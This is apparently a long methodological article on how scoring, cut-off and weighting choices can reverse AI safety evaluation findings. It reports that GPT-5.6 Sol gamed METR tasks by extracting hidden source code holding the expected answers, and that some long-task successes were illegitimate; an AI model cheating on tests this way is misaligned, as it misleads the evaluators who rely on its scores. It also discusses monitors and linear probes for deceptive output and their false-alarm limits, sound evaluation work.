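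Their argument works best when all systems forecast the same events, as in Igoe and colleagues' test. It is incomplete when each model rates its own answers, because the Brier score then rewards a model for predicting whether its answers are right but not for getting them right. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of zero. A buyer therefore needs accuracy alongside the Brier score, or a cost calculation that includes the value of a right answer.

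Chidambaram and Ge are less strict than Ferrer and Ramos and recommend reporting calibration error together with a proper score. That seems better for published evaluations, because readers use the results in different ways. Someone who follows a fixed rule, such as acting only above 90% confidence, needs to know whether predictions made with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time, even if another model has a better overall score.

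### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Can users take a stated 80% literally? | Smoothed calibration error, or ECE with several choices of bins |
| Which system gives better probabilities for the same events? | Brier score |
| Does a model's confidence show which of its answers to trust? | Resolution, or a measure of how well confidence ranks answers |
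| Would rescaling the confidence help? | Reliability |
| Which model should a user choose? | Accuracy with the Brier score, or expected cost for that use |
| Does a lead in calibration come only from higher accuracy? | Several accuracy-controlled comparisons, with their assumptions |

Evaluators also have to specify what the confidence refers to, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in one response from confidence that the model will answer a question correctly on a typical attempt. If *s*ᵢ is the stated confidence on question *i* and μᵢ is the model's true success rate on it, the second kind of Brier score is

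(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − μᵢ)².

The Brier score against a model's success rate equals, on average, the ordinary Brier score minus the variance in whether responses are right, which is μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) for a question with success rate μᵢ. A model that answers every question correctly half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 on single responses but a perfect zero on its success rate. The single-response score suits a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer, while the success-rate score suits predicting results over repeated attempts. On a set of maths problems, even perfect knowledge of whether one response was right predicted poorly whether Qwen3-8B would succeed at least once in 64 tries, with a mean squared error of 0.154. Knowing the true success rate cut the error to 0.0005.

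## Cut-offs, partial credit and combined scores

Many safety tools give a score that someone has to turn into a decision. For example, a monitor that looks for harmful or deceptive output gives each conversation a suspicion score, and its operator picks a cut-off above which a person reads the conversation. Researchers often compare such tools using a measure that needs no cut-off, but this measure can rank the tool that works worse in practice above the better one.

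### Detectors and false alarms

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off.

An operator with a limited number of reviewers cares about only one small part of that curve. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and its reviewers can handle false alarms on at most 0.1% of the harmless ones.

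| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Share of bad conversations caught | 20% | 60% |
| Bad conversations caught | 200 | 600 |
| Bad conversations missed | 800 | 400 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 17% | 38% |

Detector A has the higher AUROC, but B catches three times as many bad conversations for the same number of false alarms.

This can happen because AUROC is also the average share of harmless conversations that a bad one outranks. B puts 60% of the bad conversations above almost every harmless one, so the other 40% need to outrank only 75% of the harmless ones on average to bring the AUROC to 0.90. A puts only 20% at the very top, but its other bad conversations outrank about 94% of the harmless ones. The remaining 6% is about 62,000 harmless conversations that look more suspicious than a typical one of them. A is better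 than B mostly in a part of the ranking that no reviewer will reach. False alarm rates between zero and 0.1% cover a thousandth of the plot's width, so a detector's performance there can add at most 0.001 to its AUROC.

A could still be the better first filter. If a cheap second check could reread 100,000 conversations, the operator could accept a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, A might catch nearly all the bad conversations.

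Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) made this argument for machine-learning privacy in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A membership inference attack aims to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly compared attacks by average accuracy, but an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty violates their privacy even if it does no better than chance on everyone else. Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate below 0.1%, and most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard.

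Some work on deception now reports both AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed cut-off. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, on scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B behaved deceptively, such as by concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the cut-off set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

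Those are strong results, but a false alarm rate of 1% is ten times the rate in the example above. In the same million conversations, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 990 real ones, so at most about one alarm in eleven would be real. The two measures also use different harmless examples. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones in the test scenarios, while the false alarm rate comes from unrelated chat, which may be easier to recognise as harmless. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

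Measuring low false alarm rates also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 harmless examples, its true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. A few hundred examples can be enough to estimate AUROC reasonably well, but they are too few to measure performance at a 0.1% false alarm rate with any precision.

### All or nothing

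Capability tests also have a cut-off when they give credit only for a complete answer. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, with scores near zero up to a certain size and much higher beyond it. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model gets each step of an answer right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *L* steps right with probability *p*^*L*.

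| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Accuracy per step improves gradually, but the score for 30 steps stays close to zero for a long time, then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked much less sudden. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score. Small tests add to the effect, since a model with a success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

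The replies accepted some of this. Jason Wei's 2023 post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* points out that people often want an exact answer, and a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. So scoring explains many of the apparent jumps, but probably not all.

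Partial credit gives earlier warning of dangerous abilities, but it can also change how models rank. Suppose two models each attempt ten attacks of ten steps. Model A completes only nine steps of every attack. Model B completes four attacks and no steps of the other six. A scores 90% with partial credit and zero without it, while B scores 40% either way. A is more useful to an expert who can supply the missing step, and B is more useful to a novice who can't.

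All-or-nothing scoring can also hide large differences. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. All six tie at zero by that cut-off, but when staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. With the cut-off lowered to a contractor's level, two Claude models would have passed at analysing a data centre.

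### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of ability that depends on a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes people. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may not take two hours itself.

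According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team times experts on each task, runs the model six times per task, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve is logistic, and with the logarithm of human time as its input it has the form

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β),

where *H* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *H* × 4^(−1/β). Two models can therefore swap places between the two horizons if the one with the longer 50% horizon has a flatter curve.

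One pair did so in the data METR had published by early October 2026. The table gives the figures from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 186 (96–402) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 (52–159) |
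| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |

Opus 4.6's time horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50% success but shorter than Gemini's at 80%. The other models rank in the same order at both cut-offs. The published horizons imply a slope (β) of about 0.59 for Opus and 0.96 for Gemini. The two success curves cross at tasks of about 2.3 hours, where both models succeed 73% of the time. The curves predict success rates of 92% for Gemini and 87% for Opus on a 30-minute task, and 35% for Gemini and 50% for Opus on a 12-hour task.

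The intervals overlap so much that the swap may well be due to chance. Opus's 80% horizon could be anywhere from 27 minutes to nearly three hours, and Gemini's whole interval falls within that range. The pair illustrates how the choice of success rate can decide a ranking, but it is weak evidence that Gemini is more reliable.

The 80% horizon matters more to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it. The 50% horizon may be closer to what matters for misuse, because an attacker who can recognise success can try again. But trying again helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Like system B in the earlier example of repeated attacks, it would keep failing on many of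 the same tasks.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although one might seem natural for high-stakes work. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

The shape of the curve is another choice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes and rose close to steadily elsewhere. A slightly better model can therefore have a far longer horizon within the flat range, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

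Cheating has affected the results far more than either of these choices. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
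| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol comes just behind Opus 4.6 under the standard rule, but far ahead of every model in the earlier table under either of the other two. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although the ability to find such exploits is itself relevant to safety. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

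The problem extends beyond Sol. Metavert also cites a May 2026 METR report, which found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update puts models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that measurement is becoming more difficult.

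### What an average can hide

An average change can be close to zero because nothing changed or because large changes cancelled out. In Gringras's study of scaffolds, map-reduce raised the share of answers that resisted sycophancy by an average of 0.4 percentage points across five models, which was not statistically significant. But the share fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. On the 500 questions in the test, that is 84 more sycophantic answers from Opus and 94 fewer from Llama. Spread across five models, those two changes alone give an average of about 0.4 points, so the changes in the other three must roughly cancel out too.

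The pooled figure estimates the effect on a model drawn at random from these five, so it is no use to somebody who runs Opus in this scaffold.

Averaging over tests has the same problem. The critic set-up lowered the overall safe rate by just 0.8 points, which was within Gringras's 2-point margin and so counted as no practical difference. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, the truthfulness benchmark, rose by 4.1 points, and the effect on BBQ, the bias benchmark, depended on the type of question. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". Accuracy on these rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but on questions where the passage contained the answer, it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. An evaluator who looked only at the unanswerable questions would conclude that the critic reduced bias, while one who looked at the whole benchmark would conclude that it did harm. The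 critic may have pushed models towards "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer. Gringras saw that pattern in a separate experiment with prompts that demanded aggressive checks for bias.

### Weights that decide a ranking

Any combined score needs weights, and a plain average is also a choice of weights. The table shows two invented models on two tests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
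| Refuses requests about weapons | 98% | 90% |
| Resists sycophancy | 50% | 70% |
| Average, equal weights | 74 | 80 |
| Average, weapons weighted 3 to 1 | 86 | 85 |

Model A is 8 points better on weapons and 20 points worse on sycophancy, so it has the higher combined score only if the weapons test gets more than 2.5 times the weight of the sycophancy test (20/8). Equal weights favour B because the models differ more on sycophancy, not because anyone decided that the two tests matter equally.

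The kind of average also matters. A's failure rates are 2% and 50%, and B's are 10% and 30%. The geometric mean, which compares failure rates by their ratios, is 10% for A and about 17% for B, so A wins with equal weights. A has a fifth as many failures as B on weapons, and this counts for more in the geometric mean than in the ordinary average, where it is only an 8-point difference.

Changing the weights can even reverse the sign of the overall result in Gringras's study. Map-reduce lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points and on BBQ by about 8, barely changed the sycophancy score, and improved the refusal score by 8.4. The study reports an overall fall of 7.3 points, weighting each benchmark by its number of responses, which gives TruthfulQA and BBQ the most weight. If the four benchmarks had equal weights, the fall would be about 4.7 points. If the refusal benchmark had more than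 about 52% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, map-reduce would appear to make models safer. Few people would choose that weighting for a general safety score, but a company whose chatbot often refuses harmless requests might.

Weighting harms by how often real users request them can make rare harms almost invisible in a combined score, though it seems less arbitrary and Yu and colleagues propose something similar for refusal rates. Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku cover violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If a combined score added up the expected number of unrefused requests, about 85% would come from sexual content and 0.1% from self-harm. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests. If it refused none, the score would get only about 5% worse, and a small improvement on sexual content would cancel that out. Weighting each harm by its severity as well would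 reduce this problem.

Combined scores for ability can also hide reversals. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering comparison is more relevant to assessing a risk that depends on coding skill.

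### How reliable a combined score is

Gringras also estimated how consistently a single safety score would rank models. The estimate, called a generalizability coefficient or *G*, is the share of the variation in models' combined scores that reflects lasting differences between the models rather than the test conditions. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0 the scores would give no information about which model is safer in general.

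In a simple version, let *V* be the variance in models' true average safety and *W* the variance in how each model's relative performance changes from test to test. For an average over *k* tests,

*G* = *V* / (*V* + *W*/*k*).

More tests make the score more reliable because a model's particular strengths and weaknesses average out.

Gringras's estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Under the simple formula with four tests, 0.251 would mean that *W* is about 12 times *V*, and a combined score would need about 48 tests to reach a reliability of 0.8. At the top of the interval, the four existing tests would be enough, while at the bottom, no number of tests would help. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a combined safety score is useless, and Gringras concludes only that a number this uncertain should not be used to decide whether to release a model.

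The interval is so wide despite the study's 60,112 responses because *G* depends on differences between models and between benchmarks. The study had only six models and four benchmarks, with no sycophancy results for Gemini. Narrowing the interval would take more models and more kinds of test, since asking the same models more questions from the same benchmarks would hardly change it.

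## Checks that show whether a finding survives

An evaluator can check for most of these reversals without rerunning the models. If the responses are saved, the evaluator can grade them with a second scorer, have people label a sample, and recalculate the result with different exclusions or weights. The table lists the checks in the order an evaluator would run them.

| Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
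|---|---|---|
| Save every prompt, response and score | Storage, and secure handling of harmful text | Badly chosen questions |
| Rescore with a second scorer | One more judgment per response | Mistakes that both scorers make |
| Have people label a random sample | Many hours of work | Rare errors, and cases where people disagree |
| Read responses next to their scores | A few hours | Errors that look plausible |
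| Vary exclusions, attempts and weights | Little, unless the test needs more attempts | Choices that nobody thought to vary |
| Compute intervals that respect repeated items | Little | Scoring errors |
| Test for equivalence | A justified margin, and often a larger sample | Opposite changes that cancel out |

### Saving and rescoring

The saved record should include the exact prompt, the full response, the scorer's output and the name of the model that answered. Gringras used such records to find two problems that a file of final scores would have hidden: 2,000 sycophancy answers came from the wrong Gemini model, and 66 GPT-5.2 records contained the prompt for a different question.

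Running the test again later is a poor substitute, because the same calculation may not give the same result. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that handle images, predicted that scores computed on two graphics processors would agree to within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases, but only 37% to 41% did. The audit's scripts stop if an output file already exists, so changed code can't silently replace an earlier result.

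The second scorer should be likely to make different mistakes from the first, for example a judge from another developer. Running the first scorer twice also helps, because it shows how often its labels change. When Gringras repeated the judging, 98.3% of 10,870 labels stayed the same, so random variation in the judge can't explain its much weaker agreement with keyword scoring.

Even a multiple-choice test can need rescoring. Llama 4's responses often discuss several options before giving a final answer. When Gringras's program read the last marked answer in each response instead of the first, the model's accuracy in one test on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

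Evaluators also need to check which responses the second scorer received. Gringras had Opus 4.6 rescore 3,975 records from the refusal benchmark, but these included only 3,496 different responses, and 663 of the records contained Opus's own answers.

### Labels from people

Two scorers can share a mistake, so people should also label some of the responses, without knowing which system wrote them. They should label a random sample from each combination of system and attack, because a judge's overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in one combination. For example, a judge that mislabels 5% of responses in 19 equally sized combinations and 60% in the twentieth is right about 92% of the time overall, but its result for the twentieth is unreliable.

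With 50 labels per combination, an evaluator would almost certainly notice the 60% error rate, and would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one mistake where the rate is 5%. This takes 1,000 labels in total, or about 17 hours for one person at a minute per label. Having two people label every response, to measure how often they disagree, would double the total labeling time.

Fifty labeled responses are too few to measure a small error rate, and they may include no harmful responses if harm is rare. An evaluator can label more of the responses that a scorer flagged, then weight them by how common flagged responses are in the full set. The evaluator can also use the labels to estimate a judge's true and false positive rates, which are needed to correct the judge's results.

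Gringras's study had no human labels, only checks by language models. In one of them, GPT-5.2 agreed with 90% of the labels it could be compared with, but its agreement was much weaker on the refusal benchmark, the only one of the four that needed a judge. Gringras acknowledges that a blinded human check would be stronger.

### Reading responses next to their scores

Some errors don't show up in the statistics but are obvious to someone reading the responses. For example, the parsing bug that read the word "I" as an answer created much of the 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. Gringras had written that test's scorer late and in a hurry, without the main program's check that the letter was one of the available options.

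Gringras had also recalculated the main results under many combinations of choices, but this did not reveal the bug because changing the exclusions or weights can't fix an answer that the program has already misread.

The bug was also dangerous because its result had a plausible explanation. A researcher who expects one framework to do worse may stop looking for errors once it does. Evaluators should read examples from every system, including those that gave the expected result, and start with responses on which the scorers disagree. They should also read the prompts, since only the prompts showed that Gringras's bias test was missing answer options.

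### Intervals for repeated items

Extra attempts at the same request add less information than new requests. If an evaluator makes *m* attempts at each request, and the results for a request have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of responses is roughly the total divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests, 10% of the responses are harmful, and the correlation between responses to the same request (ρ) is 0.3. The 5,000 responses give about as much information as 163 independent ones. The margin of error on the harmful rate is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if the evaluator wrongly treats every response as independent.

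Repeated items can also make a comparison more precise. If two set-ups answer the same questions, the hard questions lower both scores, and much of that variation cancels out:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*).

For Gringras's reasoning loop, the change in the average safe rate was −0.8 points. The 95% interval was −1.7 to +0.2 when the answers were treated as independent, and −1.2 to −0.2 when the calculation accounted for the shared questions. In a set of 54 related estimates, the same correction turned 13 results from not significant to significant without changing the estimates themselves.

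### Difference and equivalence

A significance test checks whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, so a large study can find a significant effect that is too small to matter, and a small study can miss a large effect. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Gringras used a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction.

The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the change is above −2 points and one for whether it is below +2. If both pass at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

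| Result | Change | Interval | Different from zero? | Within ±2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce, all benchmarks | −7.3 pp | −8.1 to −6.4 (95%) | Yes | No |
| Reasoning loop, all benchmarks | −0.8 pp | −1.2 to −0.2 (95%) | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning loop, BBQ only | −0.2 pp | −0.7 to +0.3 (90%) | No | Yes |
| Open answers instead of multiple choice, factual recall | −1.0 pp | −16 to +15 (95%) | No | Not established |

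The reasoning loop caused an overall loss of 0.8 points. This loss is statistically significant, but it is within the 2-point margin for treating an effect as equivalent to none. The study could detect such a small change because it had about 15,000 responses for each set-up.

The last row comes from a test with only ten factual questions. The difference was not significant, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 16 points or a rise of 15, so a developer could not conclude from this test that the format had no effect.

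The choice of equivalence margin can change the conclusion. With a margin of 1 point, neither the reasoning loop nor the critic set-up would count as equivalent to a direct question, because their 90% intervals extend to −1.19 and −1.37. Evaluators therefore need to justify the margin based on the decision at stake. A 2-point change may not matter for mild bias, but it could matter a great deal for help with weapons.

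Two methods can also be equivalent on average but really differ on one test. The reasoning loop was equivalent to a direct question on three of the four benchmarks, but it lowered the score on the refusal benchmark by 5.2 points (90% interval 4.1 to 6.4).

### Specification curves

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, such as which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. To build a specification curve, researchers recalculate the result under every combination of the choices they have listed, then plot the results from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. *Multiverse analysis* is a broader name for the same approach. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: listing the choices, finding legitimate alternatives, removing implausible combinations, and running the analysis under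 every combination that remains.

Gringras's main curve varied three choices:

- benchmarks: all four, all but sycophancy, or all but the refusal benchmark
- models: all six, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek
- unreadable answers: count them as unsafe, or leave them out

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. For each, Gringras calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of a safe response with a scaffold divided by the odds without one. If a model responds safely 80% of the time without a scaffold, its odds are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 would cut them to 2 to 1, a safe response rate of about 67%.

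Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 specifications, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. The critic's effect was significant in 15 and the reasoning loop's in 12. Every specification reuses most of the same responses, so their results are not independent confirmations.

The curve is more useful for finding what a result depends on. Six of the 18 specifications leave out the refusal benchmark, so they contain only multiple-choice answers scored by a program. Map-reduce still did significant harm in all six, so its harm doesn't depend on the LLM judge. The reasoning loop's small loss seems to depend on the refusal benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, its published results average a gain of about 0.2 points, and some of its significant results in the curve were improvements.

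A wider, exploratory curve varied nine choices across five models, for 384 specifications. By design, 128 of these did not include map-reduce. Across the other 256, the median odds ratio for map-reduce was 0.76. The ratio was below 1 in 249 of them and significantly below 1 in 233 (91%). Dividing 233 by all 384 would give 61% and make the result look much weaker than it is.

The critic's effect was less consistent. It lowered the average safe rate by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but Gringras reports that it significantly improved safety in 74.2% of specifications in the wider specification curve. The choice of curve can therefore also reverse a conclusion.

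A curve covers only the choices included in it. Gringras listed 29 choices before the study, including the judge model, and neither curve covers them all. The main curve doesn't vary the scorer, although keyword scoring would have changed most of the study's findings on refusals. A reader who sees that all 18 results are significant could wrongly conclude that scoring makes no difference.

The main curve also always includes TruthfulQA and BBQ, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce did badly. Based on the published results for each benchmark, leaving out TruthfulQA would shrink the average loss from 7.3 points to between 1 and 2, and leaving out both would make map-reduce appear to improve safety by about 4 points. A fairer curve would have left out each of the four benchmarks in turn.

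### Counting good and bad specifications together

Critics object that a specification curve can make a sound result look fragile by mixing good analyses with bad ones. *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026) describes a dispute over a political science study that ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that research in the field was not robust. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified, and that the estimates became more stable without most of them.

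The same thing could easily happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose 12 specifications use a judge that agrees well with people, and none of them shows harm. An evaluator then adds 36 that use keyword scoring with different lists of refusal phrases, and all 36 show harm. The share of specifications that show harm rises from 0% to 75%, but the evaluator has learned only that keyword scoring gives a different result.

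That share is not the probability that the system is harmful. Linde and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume the most common estimate is the most likely to be right. They recommend reading each estimate together with the choices that produced it.

This is a good reason to run the human check before drawing the curve and to leave out any scorer that fails it. But an evaluator who has already seen the results could drop an inconvenient scorer as "unjustified". *Making Uncertainty Visible* points out that choosing the specifications is itself a source of flexibility, and suggests registering a small set of important ones in advance. A small set is also easier to run and read, since every added yes-or-no choice doubles the number of specifications.

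Marking the choices that matter most is more informative than counting significant results. For each of ten empirical papers, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) marks under the curve the three choices that most often overturned the published result.

### Analyses by AI agents

AI agents can now generate thousands of specifications, including some the evaluator would not have thought of. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some agents also received a short statement of belief for or against immigration. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

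The two groups of agents got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. The groups still disagreed when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

Review did not filter out the disagreement. In a larger set of analyses of the immigration question, 4,392 passed an AI reviewer, and 71% of those gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. Human experts also passed most of the final reports they read, but they agreed only modestly with one another, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

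In this set of analyses, the choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country were much more likely to give a negative result, and those that used the number arriving were more likely to give a positive one.

Miao and colleagues also propose an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run:

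*m* is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one and the share with a result at or above it.

Of the results human research teams had reported on the same question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected from random picks among the agents' analyses. The comparison set cost about $100 to build.

A low m-value can help identify a result that someone may have picked because it was extreme, but a high m-value does not show that a result is robust. An estimate in the middle of those from the 4,392 analyses would have an m-value of about 1, even though 29% of the analyses would contradict its direction. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents try, although a different agent and model ranked the human results in a very similar order.

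In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, with the quantity to estimate fixed in advance. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt strongly encouraged agents to search for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Removing the third of analyses that an AI auditor rejected narrowed this gap but didn't eliminate it.

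Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had little effect, whereas the statements of belief in the immigration study did affect results. One possible reason is that Miao and colleagues made every agent in that study try 100 analyses and pick one, which gave a belief many more chances to influence the result.

Bertran and colleagues also gave agents one human research team's documented method and let them fill in the missing details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented details mattered little. An evaluator could test a safety benchmark the same way, by giving agents its published scoring method and saved responses and seeing whether they reach the same ranking. If they don't, the published method leaves out something important.

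Neither study analysed a safety evaluation. Agents built on similar models may also overlook the same problems. The agents need the raw responses as well, because if they receive only a judge's labels, thousands of analyses will all repeat the judge's errors.

### Stating the result

After these checks, an evaluator can label each finding as robust, dependent on a named choice, or undetermined. The examples come from Gringras's study.

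| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Every defensible choice tested gives the same conclusion | Map-reduce, as Gringras built it, lowered average accuracy on TruthfulQA by 19 points (90% interval 18 to 21) |
| Dependent on a named choice | Defensible choices give different conclusions, each reasonably precise | Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by more than 2 points if the average includes TruthfulQA, but apparently not if it leaves it out |
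| Undetermined | The data can't settle the direction or rule out a change that matters | Switching to open answers changed factual recall by −1.0 point (95% interval −16 to +15) |

Evaluators who call a finding robust should always list the choices they tested. The TruthfulQA result doesn't depend on an LLM judge, and there were too few unreadable answers to explain it. But it applies to a version of map-reduce that usually removed the answer options, and restoring them recovered much of the loss for most models. A finding of no meaningful difference can also be robust, as long as the evaluator states how large a difference would count as meaningful.

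A finding that reverses under a different metric or scoring method counts as dependent on that choice only if both options are defensible. If a keyword list agrees very poorly with human labels, the evaluator should discard its result rather than present it as an equally good alternative. The headline for a dependent finding should give both results and the choice that produced each, so that readers can use the one that fits their situation.

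If two metric or scoring choices rank models in opposite orders but the models' confidence intervals overlap heavily, the ranking is undetermined, because chance could explain the reversal. This is the case for the time horizons of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rank in one order at 50% success and the opposite order at 80%.

An undetermined result is not evidence of safety. If the interval for a new safeguard's effect runs from 10 points safer to 10 points more dangerous, the developer has not shown that the safeguard is harmless. The next step is usually to test new requests, because repeating the same ones would add much less information.

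## Preregistration and reporting rules

The checks in the previous section protect readers only if the evaluator reports all of them. An evaluator who tries three scorers and two exclusion rules can still publish only the combination that makes a model look safe. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before seeing the data, the evaluator puts a dated record of the hypotheses, metrics and planned analysis in a public archive, so readers can later compare it with the published results.

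### How metric shopping produces findings

Metric shopping means trying several metrics or scorers and reporting the one that gives the preferred result. Suppose a safeguard has no effect, and an evaluator tests it on 20 independent metrics at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Half of the false findings would make the safeguard look harmful, and an evaluator who wants good news would ignore those. The chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

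Real metrics are correlated because they usually score the same responses. If every pair of the 20 test results has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false finding falls to about 42%. The chance is about 16% at a correlation of 0.9 and 5% if all 20 metrics are effectively the same.

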